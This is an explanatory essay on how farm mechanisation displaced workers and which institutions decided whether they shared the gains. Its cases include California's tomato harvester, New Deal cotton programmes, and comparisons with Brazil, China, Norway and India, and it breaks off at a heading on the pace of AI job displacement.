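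A change passes the compensation test, which Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939, if the gainers could fully compensate the losers and still be better off. It is a Pareto improvement only if at least one person gains and nobody ends up worse off. The harvester passed the compensation test by Schmitz and Seckler's estimate, but it was not a Pareto improvement because nobody compensated the pickers for their losses.

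Whether the gainers can afford to compensate displaced workers depends partly on what those workers can earn elsewhere. Suppose the $17 it cost to harvest a ton of tomatoes by hand in 1965 was all wages, and the $10 it cost by machine was $7 in wages and $3 for the machine. Growers and their customers gain $7 a ton, while workers lose $10. If the workers find no other job, the $7 gain is too small to cover their loss. If they can earn $6 elsewhere in the time saved, they lose only $4, which the gainers could pay and still keep $3. Without compensation, the gainers keep $7 in both cases.

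The number of displaced pickers is hard to establish. About 50,000 people harvested California's processing tomatoes in 1964, compared with 18,000 in 1972. But 80 to 90% of the earlier group were braceros, most of whom lost the right to work in the harvest before the machine spread. That leaves perhaps 5,000 to 10,000 other pickers, plus an unknown number of people who might have replaced the braceros if growers had kept harvesting by hand. Total harvest work fell by 59% between 1964 and 1970, although the crop grew by 12%.

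Cheaper harvesting led growers to plant more tomatoes, which created work in growing, transport and canning. Brandt and French found that this new work replaced much, but not all, of the lost harvest work, and that the new jobs tended to require more skill and pay better. Former pickers did not necessarily get these jobs. About 80% of the workers who sorted tomatoes on the machines were women, while the hand-picking crews had been almost entirely male, and growers paid the sorters 15 to 25 cents an hour less than pickers. In the later 1970s, electronic sorting eliminated another 12,000 to 14,000 jobs.

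Compensation would have been difficult to administer even if someone had offered it. *Labor Displacement and Public Policy* explains that about 700,000 people did paid farm work in California each year, but most of them worked fewer than ten days in agriculture. Many had other income, which limited their losses when growers mechanised one crop. Excluding casual workers from a compensation programme would have left out most of the workforce, but including them would have encouraged people to do a few days of farm work to qualify. *Innovations for a Shrinking Agricultural Workforce* (Charlton, Taylor and colleagues, 2019) notes that in most cases nobody identified the people who had lost out.

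Farm workers later demanded compensation. *No Hands Touch the Land*, an activist account by Science for the People, reports that a United Farm Workers representative asked a California Assembly committee to stop publicly funded research on labour-saving machines until the state had studied their social effects and arranged to compensate displaced workers. The University of California's vice-president for agriculture told the committee that none of the university's 1,500 agricultural scientists was studying the effects of its research. In 1979 opponents of the tomato harvester sued the university for developing it with public money, arguing that it had put people out of work and helped only large growers. By then, machines had been harvesting almost all of the state's processing tomatoes for a decade.

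## Which institutions decided whether displaced workers shared the gains?

From 1933 the federal government spent large sums on farming, long before anyone asked for compensation for California's tomato pickers. It paid farmers to grow less, lent them money cheaply and supported their prices, and most of the benefit went to landowners. Workers who lost their place on a farm had to rely on relief offices, labour law and schools, and landowners often had a say in how those worked too.

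### The Agricultural Adjustment Act and the sharecroppers

The average gross income of a cotton-growing family fell from $735 in 1928–29 to $216 in 1932–33, according to the sociologist Rupert Vance's *Human Factors in the South's Agricultural Readjustment* (1934). The AAA was meant to raise prices by shrinking the crop. Demand for cotton was very inelastic, so a smaller crop could bring in more money. In 1933 growers ploughed up more than 10 million acres of cotton. For 1934 they contracted to cut their acreage by about 40%, and a second law, the Bankhead Act, put a heavy tax on any cotton a farmer sold above a quota. Fishback and colleagues report that growers signed up 73% of their usual cotton acreage in 1933 and 94% in 1935.

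The government paid about 4.5 cents for each pound of cotton not grown. A sharecropper was due half a cent of this, or one ninth, although sharecroppers normally received half of the crop. In the contract, the government asked landowners to try to spread the reduction evenly among their tenants and to keep the usual number of them. It also let tenants stay in their houses and grow food on the idle land.

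Local committees checked whether landowners kept these promises. Tenants had no place on the committees, according to Holley's *The Negro in the New Deal Resettlement Program*. In the early years landowners commonly kept the cheques they were supposed to share. *An American Dilemma* notes that many of the tenants' complaints proved justified, even though the committees that investigated them were almost entirely white and included too many landowners.

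The programme also gave landowners a reason to do without croppers. In this illustrative case, a cropper works 20 acres that yield 200 pounds of cotton an acre. The landowner could instead hire day labourers for $9 an acre, and would supply the tools, seed and animals either way. The programme takes 8 acres out of cotton, and the cotton price rises from 6 to 12 cents a pound.

| | Before the programme | Cropper gets one ninth of the payment | Cropper gets half of the payment |
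|---|---|---|---|
| Acres planted | 20 | 12 | 12 |
| Value of the crop | $240 | $288 | $288 |
| Government payment | none | $72 | $72 |
| Cropper's share of crop and payment | $120 | $152 | $180 |
| Cost of day labour instead | $180 | $108 | $108 |
| Landowner's gain from dismissing the cropper | −$60 | $44 | $72 |

Before the programme, the landowner would lose $60 by dismissing the cropper. Afterwards, dismissal would save money, because the cropper's half of a more valuable crop would cost more than day labour. Dividing the payment more fairly would make dismissal more tempting, unless someone enforced the rule against dismissing croppers.

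Landowners began to replace share tenants and mules with wage labour and tractors in the 1930s, well before they could buy a mechanical picker. Whatley (1983), in *Labor for the Picking*, gives two reasons. The first is that the government had made the right to grow cotton more valuable without giving tenants a secure claim to any of it. In most states of the Deep South, croppers were legally employees paid with a share of the crop. The second is that landowners no longer needed croppers to make sure the cotton was picked, since a smaller crop took fewer pickers and the Depression had left plenty of people looking for work.

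Whatley calculated that landowners would have displaced 33% of tenants if they had all followed these incentives. The actual number of southern croppers fell by almost a third during the 1930s. This match is weaker evidence for the calculation than it seems, because some landowners kept their tenants and shared the money. Whatley suggests that a second error offset this one, because the calculation also ignored that displacement made pickers cheaper to find, which would have led to more dismissals.

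Stronger evidence comes from *New Deal or No Deal in the Cotton South* (Depew, Fishback and Rhode, 2013), which tests whether cotton counties that received more AAA money lost more croppers between 1930 and 1935. Payments might have been higher in counties that were changing for other reasons, so the paper uses the AAA's rules and each county's 1924 output to predict what it would receive. It concludes that the programme played a significant part in displacing Black and white sharecroppers, as well as Black tenants who managed their own plots, even though dismissing them broke the contract. Fishback's review of research on the period, *How Successful Was the New Deal*, reports that when payments per person rose by 10%, between 1.4 and 1.9% of these groups were displaced. If the effect grew in proportion, a county with payments 50% above its neighbour's would have lost 7 to 10% more of its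 croppers.

Lee Alston, who thought tractors had undermined sharecropping, doubted that the AAA mattered so much, because a landowner who wanted the whole payment did not have to evict anyone. Croppers had so few alternatives during the Depression that the landowner could make them sign over their part or accept a smaller share of the crop. *Time on the Ladder* (Alston and Ferrie 2005) uses a 1938 survey to study the careers of farmers in one Arkansas cotton county. The county had received more AAA money per farm resident than the state average, yet between 1930 and 1937 its croppers mostly remained croppers. Some wage workers moved up to become croppers, and some tenants moved down. But a survey of people still farming in 1938 would have missed families who had lost their plots and left, so it probably understates displacement.

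*An American Dilemma* points out that most of the cut in acreage came before 1935, but most of the fall in the number of croppers came after it. Myrdal attributes the delay to new relief agencies, which supported some workers in the off-season and so let planters keep their tenants for a while. Then the government began to pay tenants directly and raised their share. The average payment to a plantation tenant's family rose from $11 in 1934 to $27 in 1937, almost a tenth of its cash income. These larger payments gave landowners more to gain by getting rid of tenants, as in the last column of the table. The estimate by Depew and colleagues stops in 1935, so it misses the years in which that incentive was strongest.

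Whatley and Alston disagree about whether the AAA cost croppers their plots, but in both accounts landowners kept most of the AAA payments. In July 1934, croppers and tenants in Arkansas founded the Southern Tenant Farmers' Union to press for a share of the payments and an end to evictions. Some AAA officials also tried to prevent evictions, but they were dismissed after southern Democrats objected, according to Teaching American History. In 1935 Congress passed a law to protect workers who joined unions, but it did not cover croppers and tenants.

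Some former croppers found work by the day. The average pay of hired farm workers rose by about 9% when the AAA began, but Fishback thinks this may be because experienced croppers had become hired workers. If so, the average could rise even though the former croppers earned less than before and pushed some of the previous labourers out of farm work.

### Why labour law left farm workers out

Congress left farm workers out of three main parts of the New Deal. The Social Security Act of 1935 gave most industrial workers a pension and unemployment insurance but excluded farm and domestic workers. The National Labor Relations Act of the same year protected the right to organise and bargain with an employer, and it still does not cover farm workers. The Fair Labor Standards Act (FLSA) of 1938 set a minimum wage for about 54% of the workforce, but not for farm workers.

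President Roosevelt wanted the minimum wage to cover the whole economy, but southern Democrats in particular resisted, according to Derenoncourt and Montialoux's *Minimum Wages and Racial Inequality*. The law that passed covered only people who worked in interstate commerce or made goods for it, and it excluded agriculture. Four years earlier, the South had asked Congress for the Bankhead Act, which treated every cotton grower as engaged in interstate commerce so that Washington could limit the crop. Congress therefore used its power over interstate commerce to raise cotton prices for growers but not to raise wages for their workers.

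In the 1950s, a factory worker who lost a job could usually claim unemployment benefit for some months while looking for another, but a cotton picker replaced by a machine could not. Congress did not extend unemployment insurance to workers on large farms until the 1970s.

In a 1999 book, Alston and the economist Joseph Ferrie offered an explanation for these exclusions and their later end. Cotton planters needed workers who would stay through the harvest and work without constant supervision. Besides pay, many planters therefore lent workers money, housed them, called doctors for them and dealt with the sheriff on their behalf. Workers had good reason to stay because they would lose all of this if they left. Protection from white violence was especially valuable to Black workers because they had no civil rights to rely on.

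A federal pension or relief cheque would have given workers some of the same things without the planter. Planters therefore wanted to keep such programmes away from them, and they had the political power to do so. The South elected almost only Democrats, so its congressmen kept their seats for decades and rose by seniority to run important committees. Alston and Ferrie argue that this opposition weakened when tractors and mechanical pickers arrived and planters no longer needed a large, loyal workforce. On their account, southern congressmen then had less reason to fight the welfare programmes of the 1960s, and farm workers gained access to federal help at about the same time.

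The Mississippi flood of 1927 showed how employers could use relief to control workers. The Red Cross camps held 45% of the Black population of the flooded areas in three states. Hornbeck and Naidu describe how planters captured much of the aid or withheld it from people who would not do the work assigned to them. Some planters argued that free rations would "spoil" their workers. Plantation owners could apply to the Red Cross to have their labourers sent back, and the camps issued passes for their return.

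Later research that Fishback summarises found that farm labourers earned more per hour in places that received more federal relief in the 1930s, presumably because people with another source of income could hold out for higher wages. Planters who objected to relief therefore had a financial interest in doing so.

But planters did not always object to federal relief. Vance thought in 1934 that it was showing landowners how to shed responsibilities they were glad to be rid of, and Myrdal thought it helped them through the off-season. Alston and Ferrie's argument is consistent with this if planters' only concerns were relief during the harvest and who controlled it. That condition makes the argument more realistic but harder to disprove.

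Another objection is that California growers also opposed labour law for farm workers, although they relied on migrant crews and had little of the southern planters' paternalism. In the case of Social Security, the Treasury asked Congress to leave out farm and domestic workers because it would be hard to collect contributions from millions of small employers. Most of the people this excluded were white. The difficulty of collecting contributions can't explain the exclusion from union law, which didn't require any.

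Alston and Ferrie explain convincingly why planters resisted federal help in the 1930s, but less convincingly why the resistance ended, because mechanisation coincided with the planters' loss of political power. Congress extended old-age insurance to many farm workers in 1950 and 1954, when machines still picked only a small part of the southern crop. The welfare laws of the mid-1960s fit the arrival of the machines better, but they also followed the civil rights movement and a landslide that gave northern Democrats enough votes to pass much of what they wanted.

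### The minimum wage reaches farms

Extending the minimum wage was one of the ten demands of the March on Washington in 1963. Congress amended the Fair Labor Standards Act in September 1966, and from February 1967 the law covered large farms, along with hotels, restaurants, laundries, schools, hospitals and nursing homes. Nearly a third of Black workers had jobs in these industries, compared with about 18% of white workers.

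Farm workers got less from the amendments than other newly covered workers did. The law applied only to farms that used more than 500 days of labour in a quarter, or roughly seven full-time workers. Both groups started at a minimum of $1.00 an hour, but the farm minimum rose only to $1.30 in 1969, while the others reached the full $1.60 in 1971. Farm workers did not catch up until 1977. *The Economic Impact of a High National Minimum Wage* (Bailey, DiNardo and Stuart, 2020) gives official figures showing that only about half a million of the 9.1 million newly covered people were farm workers.

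Derenoncourt and Montialoux estimated the effect on pay by comparing the newly covered industries with those that had been covered since 1938:

effect on pay = change in newly covered industries − change in industries covered since 1938

Before 1967, pay had followed the same trend in the industries newly covered by the minimum wage as in the others. It then rose by 5.3% in the newly covered industries relative to the others, and the gain lasted through the 1970s. About 16% of workers in the newly covered industries had been earning less than the new minimum, and their pay rose by 34% on average. The effect was about twice as large for Black workers as for white workers. Black workers in these industries had earned about 22% less than white workers with similar schooling, experience and hours before 1967, but the difference was close to zero afterwards.

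Derenoncourt and Montialoux conclude that the extension of the federal minimum wage explains more than a fifth of the fall in the earnings gap between Black and white Americans from 1965 to 1980. They found almost no job losses in states that had no minimum wage of their own before the extension. They also found almost none in southern laundries, which they studied in detail, although more than a third of workers there had earned less than the new minimum.

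Bailey and colleagues found less reassuring results for jobs. They compared states by the share of men who had earned less than $1.60 an hour in 1966, which was 26% in Texas and 11% in New York. Wages rose about 6% more in a state like Texas than in one like New York, and overall employment fell only slightly. But in the same comparison, the share of Black men who worked at any time in the year fell 3.4%, and their annual hours fell 5%. The changes for white men were much smaller and could have been due to chance. The published version of the study, Bailey, DiNardo and Stuart (2021), gives a more cautious account of the evidence for larger job losses in some groups.

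The two studies disagree partly because they count employment differently. When Bailey and colleagues counted people with a job in a particular week, employment among Black men fell by only 1%. Derenoncourt and Montialoux point out that the larger loss appears only with a less common measure, which counts anyone who worked at any point in the year. But that measure suits farm labour better. Someone who lost six weeks of cotton weeding in early summer would probably not have been employed in a survey week in March, either before or after the change. Derenoncourt and Montialoux's earnings sample also excludes people who had worked 13 weeks or less in the previous year, which leaves out many seasonal field hands.

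Black men as a group could still have earned more in total. Bailey and colleagues estimate that Black men's annual hours fell by about 0.42% for each 1% rise in wages. A 10% rise would cut their hours by about 4% and raise their total pay by about 5%. But the whole gain went to those who kept their jobs, at the expense of those who lost work.

Field hands in the Mississippi Delta were especially exposed to the new minimum wage. Planters there had been paying about $3 for a day of ten hours or more, so a minimum of $1 an hour more than tripled the cost of a day's weeding. By then they had nearly finished switching to mechanical pickers, so weeding was the main hand work left. Many planters responded by using more weedkiller and hiring far fewer people. When Senators Robert Kennedy and Joseph Clark visited in April 1967, two months after the new minimum took effect, they found families with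 no income and hungry children.

The minimum wage was not the only cause. Federal programmes had again cut the cotton acreage, and some counties had replaced free food with food stamps, which families had to buy. The machines and weedkillers were also getting cheaper every year, so most of this work would probably have gone within a few years anyway, and the minimum wage probably ended it sooner. It came too late to raise the pay of many of the Delta's day labourers, because employers had already found a way to do without them. National averages based largely on laundries and hospitals, where employers still needed the workers, cannot show what happened to these labourers.

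### Schools

Schooling could give young people a way out of farm work before machines displaced them. States required children to attend school, but local boards decided how long the term lasted and how to divide the money. In many cotton districts, the boards closed country schools until the harvest was in and held lessons in July and August, when the crop needed little attention. Vance writes that small cotton farmers took children's field work for granted. One mule could till more cotton than a family could weed and pick, so the number of hands in the household limited its income.

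Where demand for child labour was high, families had reasons to keep children at work, and landowners had reasons not to press for better schools. Schooling spread more slowly in those places, though their children later needed it most. The white officials who ran the segregated school system also spent far less on Black pupils than on white pupils.

Education did help people leave, as Chapel and Hung found for Black southerners and Porzio and colleagues found for workers in many countries. Schooling also raised pay for those who found other jobs. Derenoncourt and Montialoux cite research that attributes 20 to 25% of the narrowing of the wage gap between Black and white workers in the late 1960s to additional years of school, and other research that attributes 15 to 20% to better schools for Black children.

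These shares are similar to their own figure for the minimum wage, but the two effects differ in timing. Almost half of the fall in the earnings gap between 1966 and 1979 came in 1967 and 1968. Schools improve gradually, and each year's new workers are only a small part of the workforce, so schooling is a poor explanation for that sudden fall and a better one for the slow narrowing before and after it.

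Schooling did little for adults who had already lost their work. A sharecropper who was 45 when the landowner bought a tractor had left school some thirty years earlier, if he had attended at all. His children might benefit, but only if the local board kept their school open during the October harvest.

### Public research and the California lawsuit

Public research helped displace farm workers without giving them any claim on the results. The federal government has helped pay for agricultural research at state universities since the Hatch Act of 1887. Scientists and administrators chose the projects, often with advice and money from growers' groups. Farm workers had no comparable way to influence which projects were chosen.

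To try to change this, California Rural Legal Assistance, a legal aid organisation, sued the University of California in 1979 on behalf of a group of farm workers and a campaign for small farms. The plaintiffs argued that the university had ignored people whom the Hatch Act was meant to help. The university replied that its research benefited the public and that a court should not decide what scientists could study.

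In 1987 a trial judge ruled that the university needed a procedure to ensure that its federally funded research took account of small family farms. An appeal court reversed the decision in 1989. The 1987 ruling would have done little for the tomato pickers even if it had stood, because it concerned small farmers, not farm workers. Farmers could at least cite the Hatch Act's references to rural life and the needs of agriculture, but no law entitled pickers to a share of the savings from the research.

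The research changed workers' lives because it gave growers a tomato harvester as soon as the bracero programme ended. Nobody can observe how much later a private firm would have produced one. Stopping the research might also have eliminated other jobs, since some growers would have planted fewer tomatoes without braceros or a harvester. The stronger complaint is that the state paid for the invention but made no plan for the people it replaced.

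### Federal farm loans

The New Deal greatly expanded lending to farmers, but on terms that suited landowners, and sharecroppers had no farm to mortgage or save. The Farm Credit Administration offered cheap mortgages for up to 75% of a farm's normal value. Fishback and colleagues cite an estimate that federal loans, together with the AAA and state limits on foreclosure, saved between 28,000 and 120,000 farms from failing in the 1930s.

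A smaller agency, the Farm Security Administration, lent to poor farmers and tenants, some of whom had been on relief. By Fishback's figures, it made 2.6% of all New Deal loans by value, while the Farm Credit Administration made 29.5%, more than eleven times as much.

Black farmers who owned land had trouble getting loans. The New Republic traces this to a 1933 decision to leave federal farm programmes under local control, which southern Democrats had demanded in return for supporting Roosevelt. White landowners sat on the county committees and could delay or refuse a Black neighbour's loan. A farmer whose loan arrived after planting time might lose that year's crop and then the farm. Government reports since 1965, including some by the USDA, have documented refusals, delays and unfair foreclosures. In 1999 the department settled *Pigford v. Glickman*, a class action by Black farmers over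 loans and other aid, and eventually paid them about $1 billion.

*Black Land Loss* (Francis, Hamilton and colleagues, 2022) estimates the present value of the farmland that Black owners lost between 1920 and 1997 at about $326 billion. The figure covers all the land lost, including any sold willingly, so it does not measure the damage done by discrimination in lending. It does show how much wealth was at stake for the families who might have benefited most when land prices rose after 1940.

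Discrimination in lending also affected workers indirectly. Farm labourers had long become owners by renting land and then buying it, and a family that could not borrow was more likely to be working someone else's land when farms mechanised. But the discrimination directly harmed owners and tenants with assets to lose, not the pickers and croppers who made up most of the displaced.

### How strong is the evidence for each?

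This ranking is based on the strength of the evidence that each institution changed farm workers' lives, for better or worse, not on how much each one mattered.

| | Effect on farm workers | Strength of the evidence | Effect on farm owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AAA payments | Many croppers lost their plots | Good: county comparisons agree with the incentives, though the total is disputed | Higher prices and most of the payments |
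| 2. Minimum wage from 1967 | Higher pay, with less work for some | Good for low-paid workers in general, weaker for field hands | Higher wage bills on large farms |
| 3. Schooling | Young people could leave for better jobs | Good for the young in general, but few studies isolate displaced families | Fewer cheap workers |
| 4. Public research | Faster loss of hand work | Clear for tomatoes, but the alternative is unknown | Lower costs, mainly for large growers |
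| 5. Exclusion from social and union law | No unemployment benefit and little bargaining power | The rules are clear, but their effect is hard to measure | Cheaper and more dependent labour |
| 6. Farm credit | Little direct help | Strong evidence of discrimination, but mostly against owners and tenants | Many kept their farms, Black owners less often |

The AAA ranks above the minimum wage because the evidence on it concerns sharecroppers themselves, while most of the people in the minimum-wage studies had never worked on a farm. The social and union laws rank low because Congress excluded farm workers in every state at once, so economists can't compare them with similar farm workers who were covered at the time.

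Help for farm owners did not automatically reach their workers. In Fishback's survey, an extra dollar of AAA payments raised a state's personal income by about 15 cents at most, and in some estimates lowered it, because the program paid owners not to grow crops that workers would otherwise have been paid to grow. An extra dollar of relief and public works spending, which went largely to people without jobs, raised a state's personal income by 25 cents to $1.10.

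## Did farm transitions in other countries go the same way?

South Korea and China moved out of farming faster than the United States did, at least in percentage points. Korea's labour surveys show that the share of workers in farming, forestry and fishing fell from about 63% in 1963 to about 18% in 1990. China's official statistics show a fall from 50% in 2000 to 37% in 2010. The World Bank's *Employment in agriculture* series, which uses International Labour Organization estimates, begins in 1991, after Korea's steepest decline.

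| | Share at start (%) | Share at end (%) | Points lost per year | Part of the remaining share lost per year (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1945–70 | 16 | 4 | 0.5 | 5.4 |
| South Korea, 1963–90 | 63 | 18 | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| South Korea, 1991–97 | 15.5 | 10.2 | 0.9 | 6.7 |
| China, 2000–10 | 50 | 37 | 1.3 | 3.0 |

Percentage points show how much work the rest of the economy had to provide, and by that measure Korea's shift was more than three times as large as America's. The last column is closer to the risk a farm worker faced, and by that measure the decline in the United States after 1945 was about as fast as Korea's and faster than China's.

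Western Europe also kept a similar pace. In Norway, primary-sector employment fell from 900,000 in 1950 to 365,000 in 1970, according to Ager, Goñi and Salvanes (2023), in *Gender-Biased Technological Change*. That is 4.4% a year, compared with about 4% for American farm workers between 1940 and 1959. (The Norwegian count probably includes dependants, since the country had only about 3.3 million people in 1950.)

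The decline of farm work in Korea stopped when other jobs disappeared, as it had in America in the early 1930s. During the Asian financial crisis, farming's share of employment rose from 10.2% in 1997 to 11.5% in 1998. Some of that rise may only reflect job losses elsewhere, which increase farming's share even if nobody returns to a farm.

### Machines and nearby factories

In the United States, higher productivity reduced farm jobs because demand for food was weak. A Brazilian district that exports soy sells at world prices, so extra output there barely lowers the price. Whether the district needs fewer farm workers depends more on whether a new method saves labour or another input, such as land.

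Brazilian farmers took up two new methods at about the same time. Genetically engineered soy, which Brazil legalised in 2003, survives weedkiller, so farmers no longer had to plough up the weeds before planting and needed fewer workers per hectare. A second maize season let them grow two crops a year on the same land, which took more work.

*Agricultural Productivity and Structural Transformation* (Bustos, Caprettini and Ponticelli, 2016) compared how the two methods affected local jobs between 2000 and 2010. Farmers might have switched to soy because factories had already hired their workers, so a simple comparison could reverse cause and effect. Bustos and colleagues therefore predicted adoption from soil and climate, using United Nations estimates of what each area could yield with old and new methods.

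Where soy was the better prospect, farms used fewer workers and local factories employed more. Each 1% rise in output per farm worker due to soy lowered farming's share of employment by 0.16 percentage points and raised manufacturing's share by about as much. A 10% rise would therefore have lowered farming's share in the average municipality from 38% to roughly 36.4% and raised manufacturing's from 10% to roughly 11.6%. At least 60% of the gain in manufacturing was in industries that neither processed the crops nor supplied the farms. Second-season maize instead drew workers into farming and reduced industrial employment.

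In Brazil, factory pay and factory employment moved in opposite directions. Industrial wages fell where soy advanced, and wages grew faster where maize advanced. Factories hired many of the workers soy farms no longer needed, and pay fell either because the newcomers pushed down wages or because they were less skilled and earned less. Employment in local services did not clearly grow, perhaps because few landowners lived near their land and spent their profits there. About a third of the adjustment came from people moving to other municipalities.

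China's government has promoted farm machinery on a much larger scale. Its subsidy budget grew from 70 million yuan in 2004 to 23.6 billion in 2015, and the share of ploughing, sowing and harvesting done by machine rose from about a third to over 70% by 2020. Yao asked whether mechanisation had moved workers into other sectors between 2015 and 2019 in *Agricultural Mechanization and Structural Transformation* (2024).

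Growing industrial cities might buy more tractors because their farm workers have already left. Yao therefore used the fact that provinces set a different subsidy for each size of tractor, while cities differ in the sizes their farmers buy:

a city's exposure = sum of (each tractor size's share of last year's local purchases × this year's provincial subsidy for that size)

For example, a mountainous city gains more when its province raises the subsidy for small tractors. Yao found no clear effect on non-farm employment. The estimate is that a typical year's tractor purchases lose a city 5,700 of its 372,000 non-farm jobs, or 1.5%, but the margin of error runs from a loss of 17% to a gain of 14%. A more precise version narrows this to between a loss of about 8% and a gain of about 6%. The official figures also leave out informal work, which accounts for nearly a third of urban employment and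 is common among migrants. The study is therefore weak evidence that machines had no effect, though it makes a large local gain unlikely.

Part of the effect may have appeared in other counties, since only about a fifth of Chinese people who moved stayed within their own. When Yao matched cities to the places their migrants came from, each extra 1,000 horsepower of tractors in those places was associated with about 500 more manufacturing jobs and 80 more wholesale and retail jobs in the city. The change in total non-farm employment was still too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

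In Yao's explanation, China's cities had been drawing workers off the land for years, so machines often replaced people who had already left. Yao points out that a country with few other jobs could not expect the same result. One side of the American argument about cotton pickers similarly holds that growers mechanised because workers were leaving.

### Women who could leave and women who could not

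American studies that link census records mostly miss women. Norway's population registers give each person a permanent number, so Ager and colleagues could follow about 380,000 women from rural districts. Many had grown up in places where milking cows by hand was the usual job for unmarried women aged 16 to 25.

Norway lifted its restrictions on imported farm equipment in 1951. During the 1950s the number of milking machines rose from about 6,400 to 39,900, and the number of women hired on farms fell by 80% between 1948 and 1961. The machines spread quickly partly because they suited small farms. A milking machine cost about 2,000 kroner, a fifth of the price of a tractor, and paid for itself on a farm with as few as four cows.

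To separate the machines from other changes, Ager and colleagues measured each woman's exposure by where she was born:

exposure = dairy cows per farm in 1929 × milking machines per farm when she was 16 to 25

A typical increase in exposure (one standard deviation) made women 2 percentage points, or about a fifth, less likely to work in farming later and 0.8 points more likely to move to a town. It also moved them up the income ranking for their birth year by almost one place in a hundred. These average effects are small, but most women in the sample never lost a milking job. Tractors do not explain the results, and women in dairy districts were not leaving at a higher rate in 1900–10, before the machines.

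The gains took a long time to arrive. Among women who turned 16 in 1970, those from districts with more exposure had incomes 26 to 36% lower in the first three years. The difference had disappeared after ten years, and after twenty, the women from these districts earned about 25% more. The early loss is smaller than it sounds, because the calculation gives great weight to anyone with no income. If three women in every hundred went from earning 10,000 kroner to nothing, the calculation would show a fall of about 24%. By the third year, about three more women in every hundred did report no income, and some of them were probably still at school.

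The published version of the study uses income rankings, which are less sensitive to this problem, and finds the same pattern. It covers about 725,000 men and women. For each extra milking machine per farm, women fell 4 to 13 places in the ranking during the first five years, according to the American Economic Association's *Technological change and the transformation of women's work in the twentieth century* (2026). The reversal began around year 15. One machine per farm is a very large difference, since the average rural district had only 7 per 100 farms between 1930 and 1970.

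Why did women need a machine to push them towards better-paid work? Ager and colleagues argue that the cost of leaving had kept them on farms. In their model, a woman moves only if

town pay × (1 − cost of moving) > farm pay

Suppose a woman earns 1,000 kroner on a farm and could earn 1,300 in town, but moving would be as bad for her as losing 30% of her town pay. The town job is worth only 910 to her, so she stays. If the machine cuts her farm pay to 850, she leaves, and her recorded pay rises from 1,000 to 1,300. She is better off than if she had stayed, but worse off than before the machine arrived. The rise in earnings may therefore exaggerate what the women gained, especially if moving separated them from their families. It also leaves out any benefit to their children, who got more education and higher incomes than the children of less exposed women.

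Men on the same farms mostly stayed in the countryside, where they could find work in construction, fishing and forestry. Women had few such jobs nearby. The towns had jobs for them in teaching, child care and offices, and most of the colleges that trained people for those jobs. More exposed women were more likely to continue their education, and their decisions to move depended partly on whether they could study near home.

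In the University of Mannheim's *Job loss due to milking machines*, Ager discusses the parallel with AI and concludes that workers need help to learn new skills in good time. The evidence for this comes from people aged 16 to 25. The study did not follow the older women, such as farmers' wives and unmarried aunts, who also lost farm work.

Older women in China did not make the same move. Yao's survey evidence, mostly from people over 45, links one extra horsepower of tractors per hectare to a 19-percentage-point fall in working-age women's chance of having a non-farm job. These women did not do more farm work instead, though working-age men were 15 points more likely to farm. One horsepower per hectare is several times what a typical city added in a year, so the usual change would be much smaller. Because this part of the study relies on actual tractor purchases rather than the subsidy rules,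 it does not show that the machines caused women to stop working. Some may have chosen to stop as their households became richer.

An experiment in the Indian state of Telangana gives clearer evidence of what happens when women cannot easily look for work elsewhere. Women there plant rice by moving seedlings into flooded fields by hand. A drum seeder, a cheap plastic device that a farmer rolls across the mud, sows the seed directly. With a drum seeder, a hectare can be planted in a day, which would take ten workers two days by hand, according to J-PAL's *Leveraging Local Governments to Support Rice Mechanization in India*. In the experiment, 205 randomly chosen village governments rented out drum seeders, with training, while 156 others carried on as before.

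About 4% of farmers in the first group used a drum seeder, compared with 1% in the second. Brownstone (2025), in *Labor Market Effects of Agricultural Mechanization*, found that even this small difference changed wages. Farmers hired 7% less female labour per acre, the rate they paid for planting an acre fell by 6%, and their profits rose by 6%. Even farmers who kept planting by hand spent 7% less on hired labour, because fewer employers were competing for the same women.

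Wages fell so easily because only 2.5% of the women worked outside their own village during the season. Men travelled for work, but many women could not without their husband's consent. The women wanted more days on the government's job scheme than they could get, and Brownstone found no sign that they had moved into other work.

The lower wages also gave farmers less reason to rent drum seeders, just as cheap labour had given American farmers less reason to buy tractors. In Brownstone's simulation, mechanisation nearly tripled when women could reach other jobs more easily, because wages no longer fell as far. It rose by 30% when public jobs replaced half of the lost work. Helping workers move to other jobs could therefore speed up displacement while making it less harmful.

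The experiment covered only two growing seasons, and Norwegian women were also losing income at that stage. Brownstone cites research on Italy, where rice regions that gave up hand planting in the 1950s later had more women in paid work than other places. But a married woman in Telangana with no savings faces a much harder move than a single 18-year-old Norwegian woman did during a long boom. The Indian women may eventually benefit, but the Norwegian result is not a good reason to expect it.

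### Who owned the land

Some families that lost wages still shared in the gain because they owned land. More than half of the women who work as farm labourers in the Telangana districts come from households that own land. These households might earn less from planting other people's rice but also pay less to plant their own. Brownstone estimates that the poorest fifth of households lost income overall, while those with the most land gained the most.

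Families with no land had no gains to offset the lost work. *Sowing change* (2025), from the International Food Policy Research Institute, identifies landless women as the clear losers from mechanised rice sowing in India. Like American sharecroppers, they depend for work on landowners who can replace them with machines. Many belong to castes and tribes that have long faced discrimination, and they lack the money to lease land or train for the few non-farm jobs. They typically plant for 30 to 40 days a season at about 240 rupees a day, so a woman who lost all of this work would lose about 7,200 to 9,600 rupees a season.

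Norwegian dairy farms were mostly small family businesses, and a family with a few cows could afford a milking machine. The savings therefore went to many households, including those whose daughters no longer had milking to do. The savings may have helped pay for the daughters' schooling, though Ager and colleagues did not test this. In Telangana, farmers with more land were more likely to use the drum seeder, even though anyone could rent one for 250 rupees a day.

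The four countries differ in too many ways to show how much each condition matters, but they show that available jobs are not enough. China had plenty of jobs, but older rural women did not take them. Displaced workers did best in Norway, where they were young and unmarried, could study, and could move to towns that were hiring. Even there, the women took ten years or more to come out ahead. Brazilian workers had factories nearby but took lower pay. The Telangana women, who had few of these advantages, lost work and wages within two seasons, although very few farmers had adopted the machine.

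## How fast could AI displacement be, judged by this record?

American businesses are adopting AI much faster than farmers adopted the tractor, but by mid-2026 economists had found no widespread loss of jobs. The farm record is a reason not to conclude much from that. The number of farm workers fell most after 1940, when tractors already supplied most farm horsepower. In Telangana, women lost work when only 4% of farmers had changed how they planted. What a machine can do, how many firms have it, how much work they do with it and how many jobs it removes can all change at different speeds.

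### From capability to job loss

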